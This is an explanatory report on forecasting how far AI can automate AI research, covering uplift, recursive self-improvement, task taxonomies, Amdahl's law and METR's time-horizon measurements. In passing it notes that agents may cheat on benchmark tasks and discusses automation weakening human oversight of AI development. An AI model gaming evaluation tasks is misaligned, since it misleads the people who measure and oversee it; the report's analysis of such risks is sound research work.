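# Forecasting how far AI can automate research and engineering, and telling progress from hype

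## What is being forecast, and what kinds of claim are made about it

Research and engineering involve many kinds of work, including choosing a question, designing an experiment, writing, debugging and running the code, and interpreting the results. AI systems now do a growing share of this work, most visibly in software and in the development of AI itself. Forecasts of where this leads range from a modest gain in productivity to AI systems that design their own successors, perhaps within a year. These forecasts are hard to compare because some are about single tasks and others about whole laboratories. They also differ in their basis, which may be a controlled test, a company's account of itself, an extrapolated trend, or a story about how events might unfold.

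Much of the confusion comes from treating the claim that an AI can do many research tasks as if it meant that an AI can do research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that shows the difference. AI agents were given the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, six days for each, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the papers' original authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but they made no substantial progress on the questions, and the graders rejected both of the agents' papers. An observer who saw only the working code might have concluded that AI could do research, while the reviews alone might not have shown how much the agents had built unaided.

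### The basic terms

An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor, without a person directing each step. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Most existing data on automated AI research comes from benchmarks. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that this data may not reflect real work. Current benchmarks mainly cover software engineering and leave out much of the rest of research, such as coming up with ideas and deciding which to pursue.

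Uplift is how many times more a person or team gets done with AI than without it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do and assesses their risks, distinguished two kinds of uplift in a survey of AI use published in May. Speed uplift compares how long tasks take. Value uplift compares how much the work is worth to the person, the team or its leadership. Suppose an AI takes ten minutes to draw extra charts that would have taken a researcher two working days by hand. The speed uplift on the charts is close to a hundredfold, but nobody would have spent two days on them, so the gain in value may be almost nothing. Measuring speed can also understate the gain, because it misses valuable projects that the researcher could attempt only with AI.

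Acceleration is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than in an earlier period, whatever the cause. An acceleration of 2 means that one year now brings as much improvement as two years used to. The cause may be something other than AI, such as a company buying more chips. Acceleration must also be defined carefully. METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) had to define "3X acceleration of progress" before asking anyone to forecast it.

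Recursive self-improvement is AI systems developing better AI systems, which then do the same, with little or no human work. People use the phrase loosely, and Anthropic has used it in two senses. In June 2026, its *When AI builds itself* reserved the phrase for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and said this had not happened yet. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that recursive self-improvement was already the main force behind advances in AI. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Amodei was by then defining it as "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI". Both statements can be true, because AI can get better at building its successors before it can do so fully autonomously. But a reader who applies the June definition to the September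 statement will believe that AI systems already build their successors unaided, which Anthropic has not claimed.

### Four levels of automation

"AI is automating research" can mean that AI finishes a task alone, speeds up a person, speeds up an organisation, or replaces the researchers. Evidence for one of these claims does not necessarily support the others.

A benchmark score is evidence of whether AI can finish a task alone. Whether AI makes a person faster also depends on whether the task was worth doing, how long the person spent describing it, and how long they spent checking the answer. Making individuals faster does not necessarily make their organisation faster. Anthropic is the best-documented case. METR spent about eleven weeks in the late summer and autumn of 2026 examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. In informal polls, employees who used the most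 capable internal model estimated they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Meanwhile, Anthropic's own capabilities index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into a single number, had been rising about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025.

The two figures measure different things, so they do not contradict each other. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR still treated the polls as very weak evidence, because staff had answered with little effort and because a gain for one person is not a gain of the same size for the company. The second reason would hold even if every employee had judged their own work correctly, since twelve times as many experiments would still have to wait for the same chips.

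Replacing researchers is different from speeding them up. METR's understanding was that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions, fully on its own, to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers described signs that this might come soon. So the organisation had sped up considerably with its researchers still in place. The essay *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* gives a reason to expect this. People and AI systems have different strengths, and combining them can shorten the researcher's cycle of trying something and learning from it long before an AI can carry out a whole project. The title goes too far, though, because if agents fail at whole projects, a company cannot yet run thousands of artificial researchers in parallel, and the most dramatic forecasts depend on that.

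### Six kinds of claim

It also matters whether a claim rests on a real-world result, a measurement under test conditions, a self-report, an extrapolation, a scenario or thought experiment, or fiction. These categories cover nearly every claim in this debate.

In 2025 the main proceedings of ACL, a leading conference on language technology, accepted a paper by Zochi, an AI system from the developer Intology, with people helping to prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers. This shows that such an acceptance is possible, but not how often it happens. As Kirgis and colleagues point out, a developer can generate papers cheaply, submit many and announce only the acceptances. Acceptance is also a noisy signal of quality. When NeurIPS, another leading conference, sent the same submissions to two separate committees, the results implied that about half the accepted papers would have been rejected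 if reviewed again.

A measurement under test conditions can show how often an AI succeeds and at which tasks, because someone fixed the task and the scoring in advance and counted the failures. The experiment with the two unpublished papers is an example. Kirgis and colleagues repeated it on one of the papers with a different model and different supporting software, and saw nearly all the same failures, so the failures are less likely to be an accident of the set-up. But the experiment covered only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were grading. Measurements also go out of date, and both developers whose models were used have since released stronger ones. Measurements are also harder to check when the data are withheld. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that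 METR had found most informative.

People and companies also report on their own work, sometimes using information that nobody else can have. In June, Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase and that its engineers were shipping roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025 (Fortune, 2026). This is good evidence about the amount of code but much weaker evidence about research. Thomas Kwa of METR, writing in a personal capacity, uses the eightfold figure as a starting point for estimating how much a researcher's total effective output rose, since code is only one part of that output. Staff surveys have other problems. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic issued in February and found that the report's staff survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of the sample size, the coarseness and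 framing of the questions, and the difficulty people have in giving calibrated answers to such questions.

AI companies' reports on their own progress can understate it as well as exaggerate it. A company has a reason to exaggerate its speed when it is about to sell shares, and to understate it when it is approaching a safety threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 understated the acceleration then under way. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

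An extrapolation extends a measured trend. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, starts from METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, and remarks that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Such a forecast depends on the trend continuing and on the trend measuring what matters. Zvi grants that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck. The second condition gets less attention. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) complains that forecasters extend whatever is easy to measure, such as computing power or the length of task an AI can complete, when they want to know how close AI is to doing AI research.

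Scenarios and thought experiments describe what would follow if an assumption were true. The best-known scenario is AI 2027, a 2025 story in which AI systems take over AI research and set off a runaway improvement in capabilities. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes a simpler version by Tom Davidson of the nonprofit Forethought Research. If an AI could do research as well as a top human scientist, a company could run thousands or millions of copies, where today perhaps a few dozen people produce the biggest innovations. Such exercises are useful for finding the step on which the conclusion depends. Davidson identifies one when he concedes that limited computing power is the strongest objection. The exercises cannot show that the assumption will come true, and each added detail makes a story less likely to happen as written, even if it makes the story feel more convincing.

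Fiction like the *Terminator* films, with their machine intelligence Skynet, does not try to forecast. Its events happen because the plot needs them, so they are not evidence for or against any claim about what AI will do. AI systems that build better AI systems are not impossible just because a film has used the idea.

### Hype, and the same error in reverse

Hype can be defined as a claim stronger than its kind of evidence allows. In 2025 METR published a study that measured the length of task AI systems could complete and extrapolated the trend. Many people took it as confirmation that AI able to replace most workers would arrive within five years. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* objected that the study provided little evidence about that, beyond some evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. Readers had treated a measurement of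 tasks, plus an extrapolation, as a finding about jobs. A claim can be hype under this definition and still turn out to be true, because it is judged against the evidence available when it was made.

Dismissing a demonstrated result, like hyping one, claims more than the evidence allows. Examples are responding to the accepted ACL paper with "AI cannot write a publishable paper", or to METR's figures with a joke about science fiction. Making a forecast that turns out to be wrong is different from dismissing evidence. Zvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. Those forecasts now look too low, but they were made in good faith.

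### History: what researchers expected in 2023 and 2024

The forecasts in this part are history. Researchers made them before the systems of 2025 and 2026 existed, and they are not current estimates.

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. The respondents had published at six leading AI venues and were about 15% of those contacted. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a similar 2022 survey. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date for a 50% chance was 2116.

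The survey's forecasts for when AI could do every task and every occupation are 2047 and 2116, a gap of 69 years, even though an occupation looks like a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap but suspected the wording of the questions, which affected answers elsewhere in the survey. Researchers asked to name the year by which "every task" would have a 50% chance put it 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities in fixed years put it 34 years away. Transformer later misreported 2047 as the date for "every job".

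The narrower predictions have had mixed results. Respondents gave even odds that AI would prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals within 22 years and solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27. AI systems had done both by the end of 2026. Respondents gave 19 years for researching and writing a high-quality machine-learning paper, and the two rejected papers suggest that this was still a real obstacle in the summer of 2026. Grace and colleagues had cautioned that their respondents were experts in AI, not in forecasting. This may show slightly in the respondents' answers about which occupations would be among the last to be automated, where they most often chose "Computer and Mathematical", a category of work similar to their own.

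For *Automation of AI R&D*, David Owen (2024) of the research group Epoch AI interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for an hour each. They disagreed about the pace of automation. Two expected AI agents to write and run experiments from plain-language instructions within five years. Based on how these two said they spent their time, that might cover half their work or more. Four expected better assistants but little full automation. Two expected a modest effect, and one participant called a productivity gain of 20 to 50% an extremely optimistic upper bound.

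All eight interviewees expected automation over the following five years to concentrate on coding and debugging, ahead of forming hypotheses or analysing results. Most of them also thought that engineering took most of the time, while planning and choosing hypotheses took little time but determined whether a project was worth anything. Eight people is a small sample, but the order they predicted has held up well, since the agents of 2026 failed at the work they had expected to be automated later. The lowest estimates of how fast automation would advance have fared badly.

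### Why the automation of AI research matters

As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at leading AI companies. Researchers at Anthropic still use the agents mainly as assistants, and fully autonomous contributions are still uncommon there.

AI research gets special attention because its product is more capable AI. Unlike an AI that automates bookkeeping, an AI that improves how companies train models may help make the model that finds the next improvement. In the 2023 survey, 299 respondents considered a strong form of this argument, that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer was that the argument had about an even chance of being broadly correct. Chan and colleagues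 think at least some speed-up is plausible, but note that shortages of computing power and the difficulty of fitting AI into real work could reduce it.

Faster progress would bring both the benefits and the dangerous capabilities of AI sooner. Laws, institutions and displaced workers would have less time to adjust. Chan and colleagues argue that safety research might also fall behind, because safety is harder to measure than capability, and hard-to-measure work may be harder to speed up. According to Scientific American, Anthropic said in June that it wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, because society and alignment research (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend) might need time to catch up.

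Another worry is that automation could weaken oversight. If fewer people did the research by hand, fewer would understand it well enough to notice an error, and a very small group could end up controlling AI development. But AI systems leave far more complete records of their work than people do, and AI could help check those records. Chan and colleagues define the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that AI development needs and the oversight it gets. They consider it an open question whether automation will widen or narrow this gap.

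## Listing the tasks that make up research, and what automating some of them achieves

The agents that worked on two unpublished papers did all the engineering but made no real progress on the research questions. Forecasting from a result like that requires knowing what else research involves and how much depends on it, which a trend line doesn't show. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's time horizon, which tracks the length of task an AI can complete. An AI that can retrain a small language model may be no use for coordinating five projects at once, across a million lines of code, with no clear test of success. A list of tasks at least shows which parts of the job a higher score covers.

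Economists usually study automation by breaking jobs into tasks, and their standard source is O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of about 1,000 occupations. The entry closest to a researcher at a leading AI company is "Computer and Information Research Scientists". Its first listed task is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving computer hardware and software. That describes almost everything an AI engineer does, so a forecaster would learn very little from hearing that AI had automated it.

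### Epoch AI's taxonomy

In June 2026, Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho of Epoch AI proposed a finer list for AI research alone, with more than sixty tasks in six categories that follow the research cycle. Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists the categories as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate.

Each category has inputs and outputs. "Run" might start with a finished benchmark and its supporting software, and end with a set of results. It has three subcategories: watching training and evaluation runs and fixing those that go wrong, keeping large clusters of chips working and in use, and keeping the systems that serve a model to its users stable. Epoch AI divided the subcategories into individual tasks, and split a task whenever AI might plausibly automate its parts at very different times. It also listed tasks in more detail where the work calls for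 "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, because people disagree about how soon AI will have taste.

Every task has a rating from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it.

| Rating | What AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Everything |
| 1 | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | Works as before |
| 2 | Assists, with real gains on parts of the task | Mostly drives, and reviews everything |
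| 3 | Collaborates, doing large chunks | Directs closely, makes the decisions, joins the pieces |
| 4 | Leads, doing most of the task from a high-level request | Supervises, corrects course, approves |
| 5 | Works autonomously from end to end | Little or nothing |

The list came from a literature review and brainstorming, and the ratings are the three researchers' own judgment, which they call quite subjective. They published it as a first attempt, in an Epoch AI newsletter for informal pieces that give only their writers' views. They also point out that nobody knows which of the tasks AI would have to take over to set off runaway progress. Some tasks may become unnecessary. For example, human researchers write memos summarising their findings, but AI systems that communicate differently might not need to. Future systems might even make progress in ways that do not resemble human research.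 A list of human tasks could therefore make full automation look further away than it is, though leaving a task off the list would have the opposite effect.

### Which tasks rate high and which rate low

*ZGCM-1* (2026), a paper about a new open model, includes ratings by nine core contributors who had just built it. Each rated AI's role in eleven kinds of task on the team's own five-level scale, and the team then agreed on a level for each task. Two reached level 4: experimentation and monitoring, and deployment engineering. Model architecture design and learning algorithm design were lowest, at level 2, where AI carries out procedures that people have specified, and no contributor rated either above level 3. The other seven kinds of task were at level 3.

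Nine colleagues judging their own project are a small sample, and their scale differs from Epoch AI's. But other evidence also suggests that AI is further along in operational work than in choosing what to do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into doing the work, reviewing it and making the decisions, and finds decision-making the least automated. People still set the overall direction and decide whether to go ahead with the most consequential steps. AI's success also varies within engineering. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents succeeded far more often at monitoring training runs than at writing the code that serves models.

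Anthropic has used Epoch AI's scale to rate its own research and development, drawing on Slack messages and other internal records. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the work (level 4 on the scale) in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none of the measured areas had reached level 5. Anthropic acknowledged that there is no standard method for such measurements and that AI systems may be evaluating work that AI produced, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

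At level 4, a person still supervises the work and approves the result, so the rise to 26% does not show that companies are increasingly handing over important decisions, such as safety assessments and whether to deploy a model. Pistillo and colleagues interpret the rise that way, and they may be right that this is happening, but it would take other evidence to show it.

### The arithmetic of partial automation

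Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and AI speeds up 60 hours of that work tenfold. That part now takes 6 hours and the rest still takes 40, so the whole project takes 46 hours. It goes only about 2.2 times as fast.

In general, let *s* be the share of the original time that AI speeds up, and *k* how many times faster that share becomes. The new time, as a fraction of the old, is (1 − *s*) for the untouched work plus *s*/*k* for the rest. The total speedup is the old time divided by the new:

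speedup = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

If a share *s* of the work is done *k* times faster, that share takes *s*/*k* of the original total time. As *k* grows, *s*/*k* shrinks towards zero, so the overall speedup can never exceed 1/(1 − *s*). Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, from a 1967 argument about how much a program gains from running on many processors at once. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same reasoning to work done with AI, treating the novel part of a task as the part that stays slow.

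| Share of time sped up | Total speedup if that share goes 10 times faster | Ceiling, however fast it goes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

When AI does 60% of the work, a much better model for the same tasks adds little, since even an infinitely fast one would raise the speedup only from 2.2 to 2.5. Extending AI to more of the work helps more. Each extra ten percentage points saves 9 of the original 100 hours, which is a growing share of the time the project still takes. Going from 50% to 60% cuts the project from 55 hours to 46, making it 1.2 times as fast. Going from 80% to 90% cuts it from 28 hours to 19, making it about 1.5 times as fast. Pistillo and colleagues conclude from this that the closer a company is to full automation, the more it loses by keeping people in the remaining steps.

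They also cite a figure from Anthropic that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time idle, waiting for a person. For a job done in a single session, an infinitely fast Claude would make the job only 1.25 times as fast, while removing the waiting would make it five times as fast. Neither number applies to the whole company, because a researcher may have a dozen sessions open, and an idle session matters little if the researcher is busy with another.

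### What the formula leaves out

Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same project with the same mix of tasks. In practice, they do more of the tasks that have become faster. *The Novelty Bottleneck* cites as a counterpoint Gustafson's law, the 1988 observation that people given a faster computer tend to take on a larger problem instead of finishing the old one early. If some tasks become ten times faster, a researcher who still spends 60 hours on them and 40 on the rest gets through what used to take 640 hours. That work is worth 6.4 times as much only if the extra experiments are as useful as the first ones, and they usually are not.

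The elasticity of substitution measures how far cheap work can replace expensive work. If one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, the elasticity is the percentage by which people increase their use of it relative to the other. Suppose a researcher can either think for a day about which of five settings is best or try all five. If experiments come to cost a tenth as much relative to thinking, an elasticity of 0 leaves the ratio of experiments to thinking unchanged, an elasticity of 1 raises it tenfold, and an elasticity of 2 raises it a hundredfold.

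In the standard model with a constant elasticity, written σ, and with the researcher dividing the time as well as possible, the total speedup becomes

speedup = ((1 − *s*) + *s* · *k*^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1))

When σ = 0, this is Amdahl's law again. The expression is undefined at σ = 1, but its limit there is *k* to the power *s*. The table shows what happens when AI speeds up 60% of the work.

| Elasticity of substitution | Total speedup at *k* = 10 | Ceiling, however large *k* is |
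|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 6.25 |
| 1 | 4.0 | None |
| 2 | 6.4 | None |

So there is a ceiling only if the elasticity is below 1, and even then it may be well above the ceiling Amdahl's law gives. Two forecasters who agree about every task on the list can still reach very different results if they assume different elasticities. There is also little reason to expect the elasticity to be a single fixed number. *GATE* (2025), which presents Epoch AI's economic model of automation, uses one constant parameter for how human and AI labour combine, but says the real pattern is probably more complex and variable over time.

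Steps that involve no human work, such as waiting for training runs, can also limit the speedup from automation. If a ten-week project includes four weeks of such waiting, infinitely fast staff would make it only 2.5 times as fast. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power in AI research, which measures how easily one can replace the other. In its baseline model they are strong substitutes, so automated researchers could keep speeding up progress without many more chips. An alternative model accounts for the growing cost of experiments at the scale of the largest AI models, and its estimate of the elasticity is close to zero. The data on research computing and wages are limited, and the answer depends on whether progress needs experiments of that size.

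*LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* argues that a model with strong taste would learn more from less computing power, because it would pick the right experiments to run. If so, it matters a great deal which tasks AI takes over. An AI that chooses better experiments would reduce the number waiting for chips, whereas one that only writes experiments faster would add to it.

### "The last tasks will hold everything back"

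Economic models also support this conclusion. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) uses the economist Pascual Restrepo's formal definition of a bottleneck. A task is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the amount of that task, or the value of one more unit of it, also grows without limit. If no amount of computing power can do such a task, adding more cannot get around it. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews several economic models in which these "weak links" keep automated research from producing explosive growth.

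But a ceiling can be very high. If the last 1% of the work never got any faster, Amdahl's law would still allow a hundredfold speedup. The ceiling also rises as the share of work that only people can do shrinks. If AI keeps halving that share, from 40% of the original time to 20%, 10% and 5%, the maximum speedup doubles each time, from 2.5-fold to 5, 10 and 20. *Bridging Distant Ideas* also describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) represents this with a parameter, the percentage by which the human-only share of tasks shrinks for each 1% improvement in technology. If the share shrinks too slowly, those tasks come to determine the pace of progress.

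The conclusion therefore holds only if the remaining tasks are hard to replace, take up a substantial share of the time, and stay that way. So far there is little public evidence of such a barrier in AI research. METR saw no barrier at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration, but Zvi notes that the company redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

Even without a barrier, progress might not feed on itself, because new ideas may become harder to find as fast as AI gets better at finding them. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is similar to Anthropic's, and calculate that each extra point would have to raise the productivity of AI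 research by at least 15% for the acceleration to sustain itself. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents arrived. They stress that both numbers are uncertain, and think the actual figure has been rising.

### "The last tasks will fall soon too"

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence for the opposite conclusion. In the study, experienced workers made more than 60,000 evaluations of AI performance on over 6,000 text-based tasks from across the US economy. Performance rose broadly, with little sign of AI suddenly mastering one narrow group of tasks after another, a pattern that could leave the remaining tasks out of reach for years. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the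 trend continues, the best models will complete most text-based tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030.

The study is good evidence against a barrier that keeps AI from doing ordinary office work. It is weaker evidence about research, because it covered only tasks that a language model could attempt in text, and its 2030 projection is for "minimally sufficient quality". A summary that meets this standard is still useful, but choosing a research direction only that well could waste months of computing.

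It is also hard to guess which tasks AI will automate last. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, a writer at the institute tested AI on parts of their job. When asked to move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, the AI had serious trouble with the footnotes, which few people would have expected to be an obstacle. The writer gave AI a 10% chance of managing the whole task by the end of 2026, and even then very slowly, and a 50% chance by the middle of 2028.

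People may keep some tasks even after AI can do them. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish work that AI can do as well and as cheaply as people from work it has taken over, since regulation or slow adoption can separate the two by years. A company might also keep people in charge of approving training runs and releases so that someone is accountable for them. Anthropic's jump from under 1% to 26% in six months shows how quickly work can reach level 4, but it is weak evidence about the step to level 5, which requires people to give up supervising the work as well as doing it.

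### Reading a share of tasks as a share of progress

Under Amdahl's law, the maximum speedup from automating research tasks depends on the share of researchers' time those tasks take, not on the number of tasks. Suppose AI takes over 54 tasks on a list of 60, and the other six fill 40% of researchers' time. Research can then go at most 2.5 times as fast, even though 90% of the tasks are automated. The most common mistake is to conclude from the 90% figure that 90% of progress in AI research is now automatic, or that progress must be about ten times as fast.

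The time a task takes also doesn't measure how much it contributes to progress, so judging automation by the hours it saves can understate its importance. Owen's interviewees spent little time choosing hypotheses, though the choice was important. Automating it would save very few hours, so Amdahl's law would show almost no gain. But if the AI's hypotheses were much better than people's, progress could speed up sharply.

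Anthropic's figure of more than 90% at level 3 or above is easy to misread this way because it resembles the *s* in the formula. But level 3 describes who does the work, not how much faster it gets done. Even if the 90% were a share of the original time, the total speedup would be 1.4 if that work went 1.5 times as fast, and 5.3 if it went ten times as fast.

The share also depends on when someone measures it. In the 100-hour project, the sped-up work took 60% of the time before AI and takes 6 hours out of 46, or 13%, after. A researcher who kept a diary only after adopting AI would badly underestimate how much had changed. An index based on work records could overstate the change, as a count of lines of code can. The index would rise if agents took on thousands of small jobs that nobody had bothered with before, even if people still led all the work they had led in February.

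## Reading measurements of how long a task AI can finish

The usual measure of how large a job an AI system can finish alone is its time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task. Knowing that AI leads a quarter of a company's research work isn't enough to work out its time horizon. METR introduced the measure in March 2025, and its chart of horizons against release dates has become one of the most cited pieces of evidence about the pace of AI. The *New York Times* compared the trend to Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip grew exponentially for decades. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), by two statisticians at UC Berkeley, notes that the chart also helped build support for slowing AI development.

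The hours in a two-hour horizon measure how difficult a task is, not how long an AI works unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The measure also applies only to work that forms a single job. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could divide them up.

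### How METR calculates a horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. An agent might have to implement a function or train a program to sort data into categories. Each task comes with written instructions, and a program scores the result.

METR then pays professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. These professionals average about five years of relevant experience, and a typical task gets about four attempts. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is an average on a logarithmic scale. If one person took an hour and another took four, the geometric mean is two hours. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks, for instance because too few people succeeded, and used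 an expert's estimate instead.

METR next connects the AI model to software that gives it tools, adjusts that software on a small, separate set of tasks, and launches six independent runs of every task in the main set. Reviewers recheck any run in which the agent may have cheated.

Success usually becomes less likely as tasks get longer, so METR fits a logistic curve to each AI's results. This is an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. Its equation is

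ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* · log₂(*t*)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *p* is the AI's chance of success, *α* reflects the AI's overall ability, and *β* is the slope, which sets how fast success drops off each time the task doubles in length. The left-hand side is the natural logarithm of the odds. At 50% the odds are 1 to 1 and their logarithm is zero. At 80% the odds are 4 to 1 and their logarithm is about 1.386. The 80% horizon therefore lies 1.386/*β* doublings below the 50% horizon:

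*t*₈₀ = *t*₅₀ / 2^(1.386/*β*)

METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, or 289 minutes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported METR's 80% horizon for the model as 27 minutes. The 50% horizon is 10.7 times as long, which is 3.42 doublings. Dividing 1.386 by 3.42 gives a slope of about 0.405, which means that each doubling of a task's length cut the model's odds of success by a third.

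The slope can change how two models compare. OpenAI's GPT-5, from a few months earlier, had horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. Opus 4.5's horizon was therefore twice as long at 50% but hardly longer at 80%. Some of that difference may be noise. Nguyen and Fithian found that a version of the method that gives all AIs the same slope predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's separate slopes on eleven of twelve measures. With a shared slope, a model with twice another's 50% horizon also has twice its 80% horizon.

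The last step is to plot each AI's horizon against its release date on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling appears as a straight line. The curve fitting does not use release dates, so the method does not build in the trend.

A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If an agent always fails a third of the tasks, running it several times and keeping the best result can't raise its success rate above about two thirds. If each run instead had an independent 50% chance of success on every task, three runs would produce at least one success 87.5% of the time.

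### The measurements from 2025 to November 2026

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the time a task took human experts strongly predicted whether an AI would succeed at it. It also found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth since 2023 has been faster, but people still quote the seven-month figure, which describes the period from 2019 to early 2025.

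In January 2026 METR released a revised version called Time Horizon 1.1, or TH1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. Many of the old tasks had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or an easy way to cheat. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and used estimates for the rest.

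Under TH1.1, the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with every 165 days under the old tasks. That raises the estimated growth from about 4.6 times a year to nearly sevenfold. Most of the models were the same in both calculations, but on the new tasks, estimates for older models fell and estimates for recent ones rose. One version of GPT-4 went from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5 went from 138 minutes to 214. METR attributes these changes to a slightly different mix of difficulty in the new tasks. The uncertainty ranges for the two doubling times overlap, so the revision is weak evidence that progress was faster than METR had thought, and better evidence that the measured doubling time depends on the choice of tasks.

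By early 2026 the best models failed few of the tasks in METR's suite. METR fits a logistic curve to a model's successes and failures to find the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, and with few failures that length can be very uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66. The top of that range is more than twice the length of the suite's longest task, which is about 30 hours. METR's first estimate, in February, was 14.5 hours, before it corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March.

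Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May, reached roughly 16 hours. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* relayed METR's caution that measurements at that level are noisy, and METR put a notice on its chart that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. "16 hours or more" therefore describes this model's result better than any exact number. The best systems were solving nearly all of the benchmark, which is called saturation. This limited how precisely METR could measure the strongest models, but it isn't evidence that they had stopped improving.

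METR responded by building a harder suite of tasks, TH2, and published results from it on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR estimates that some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

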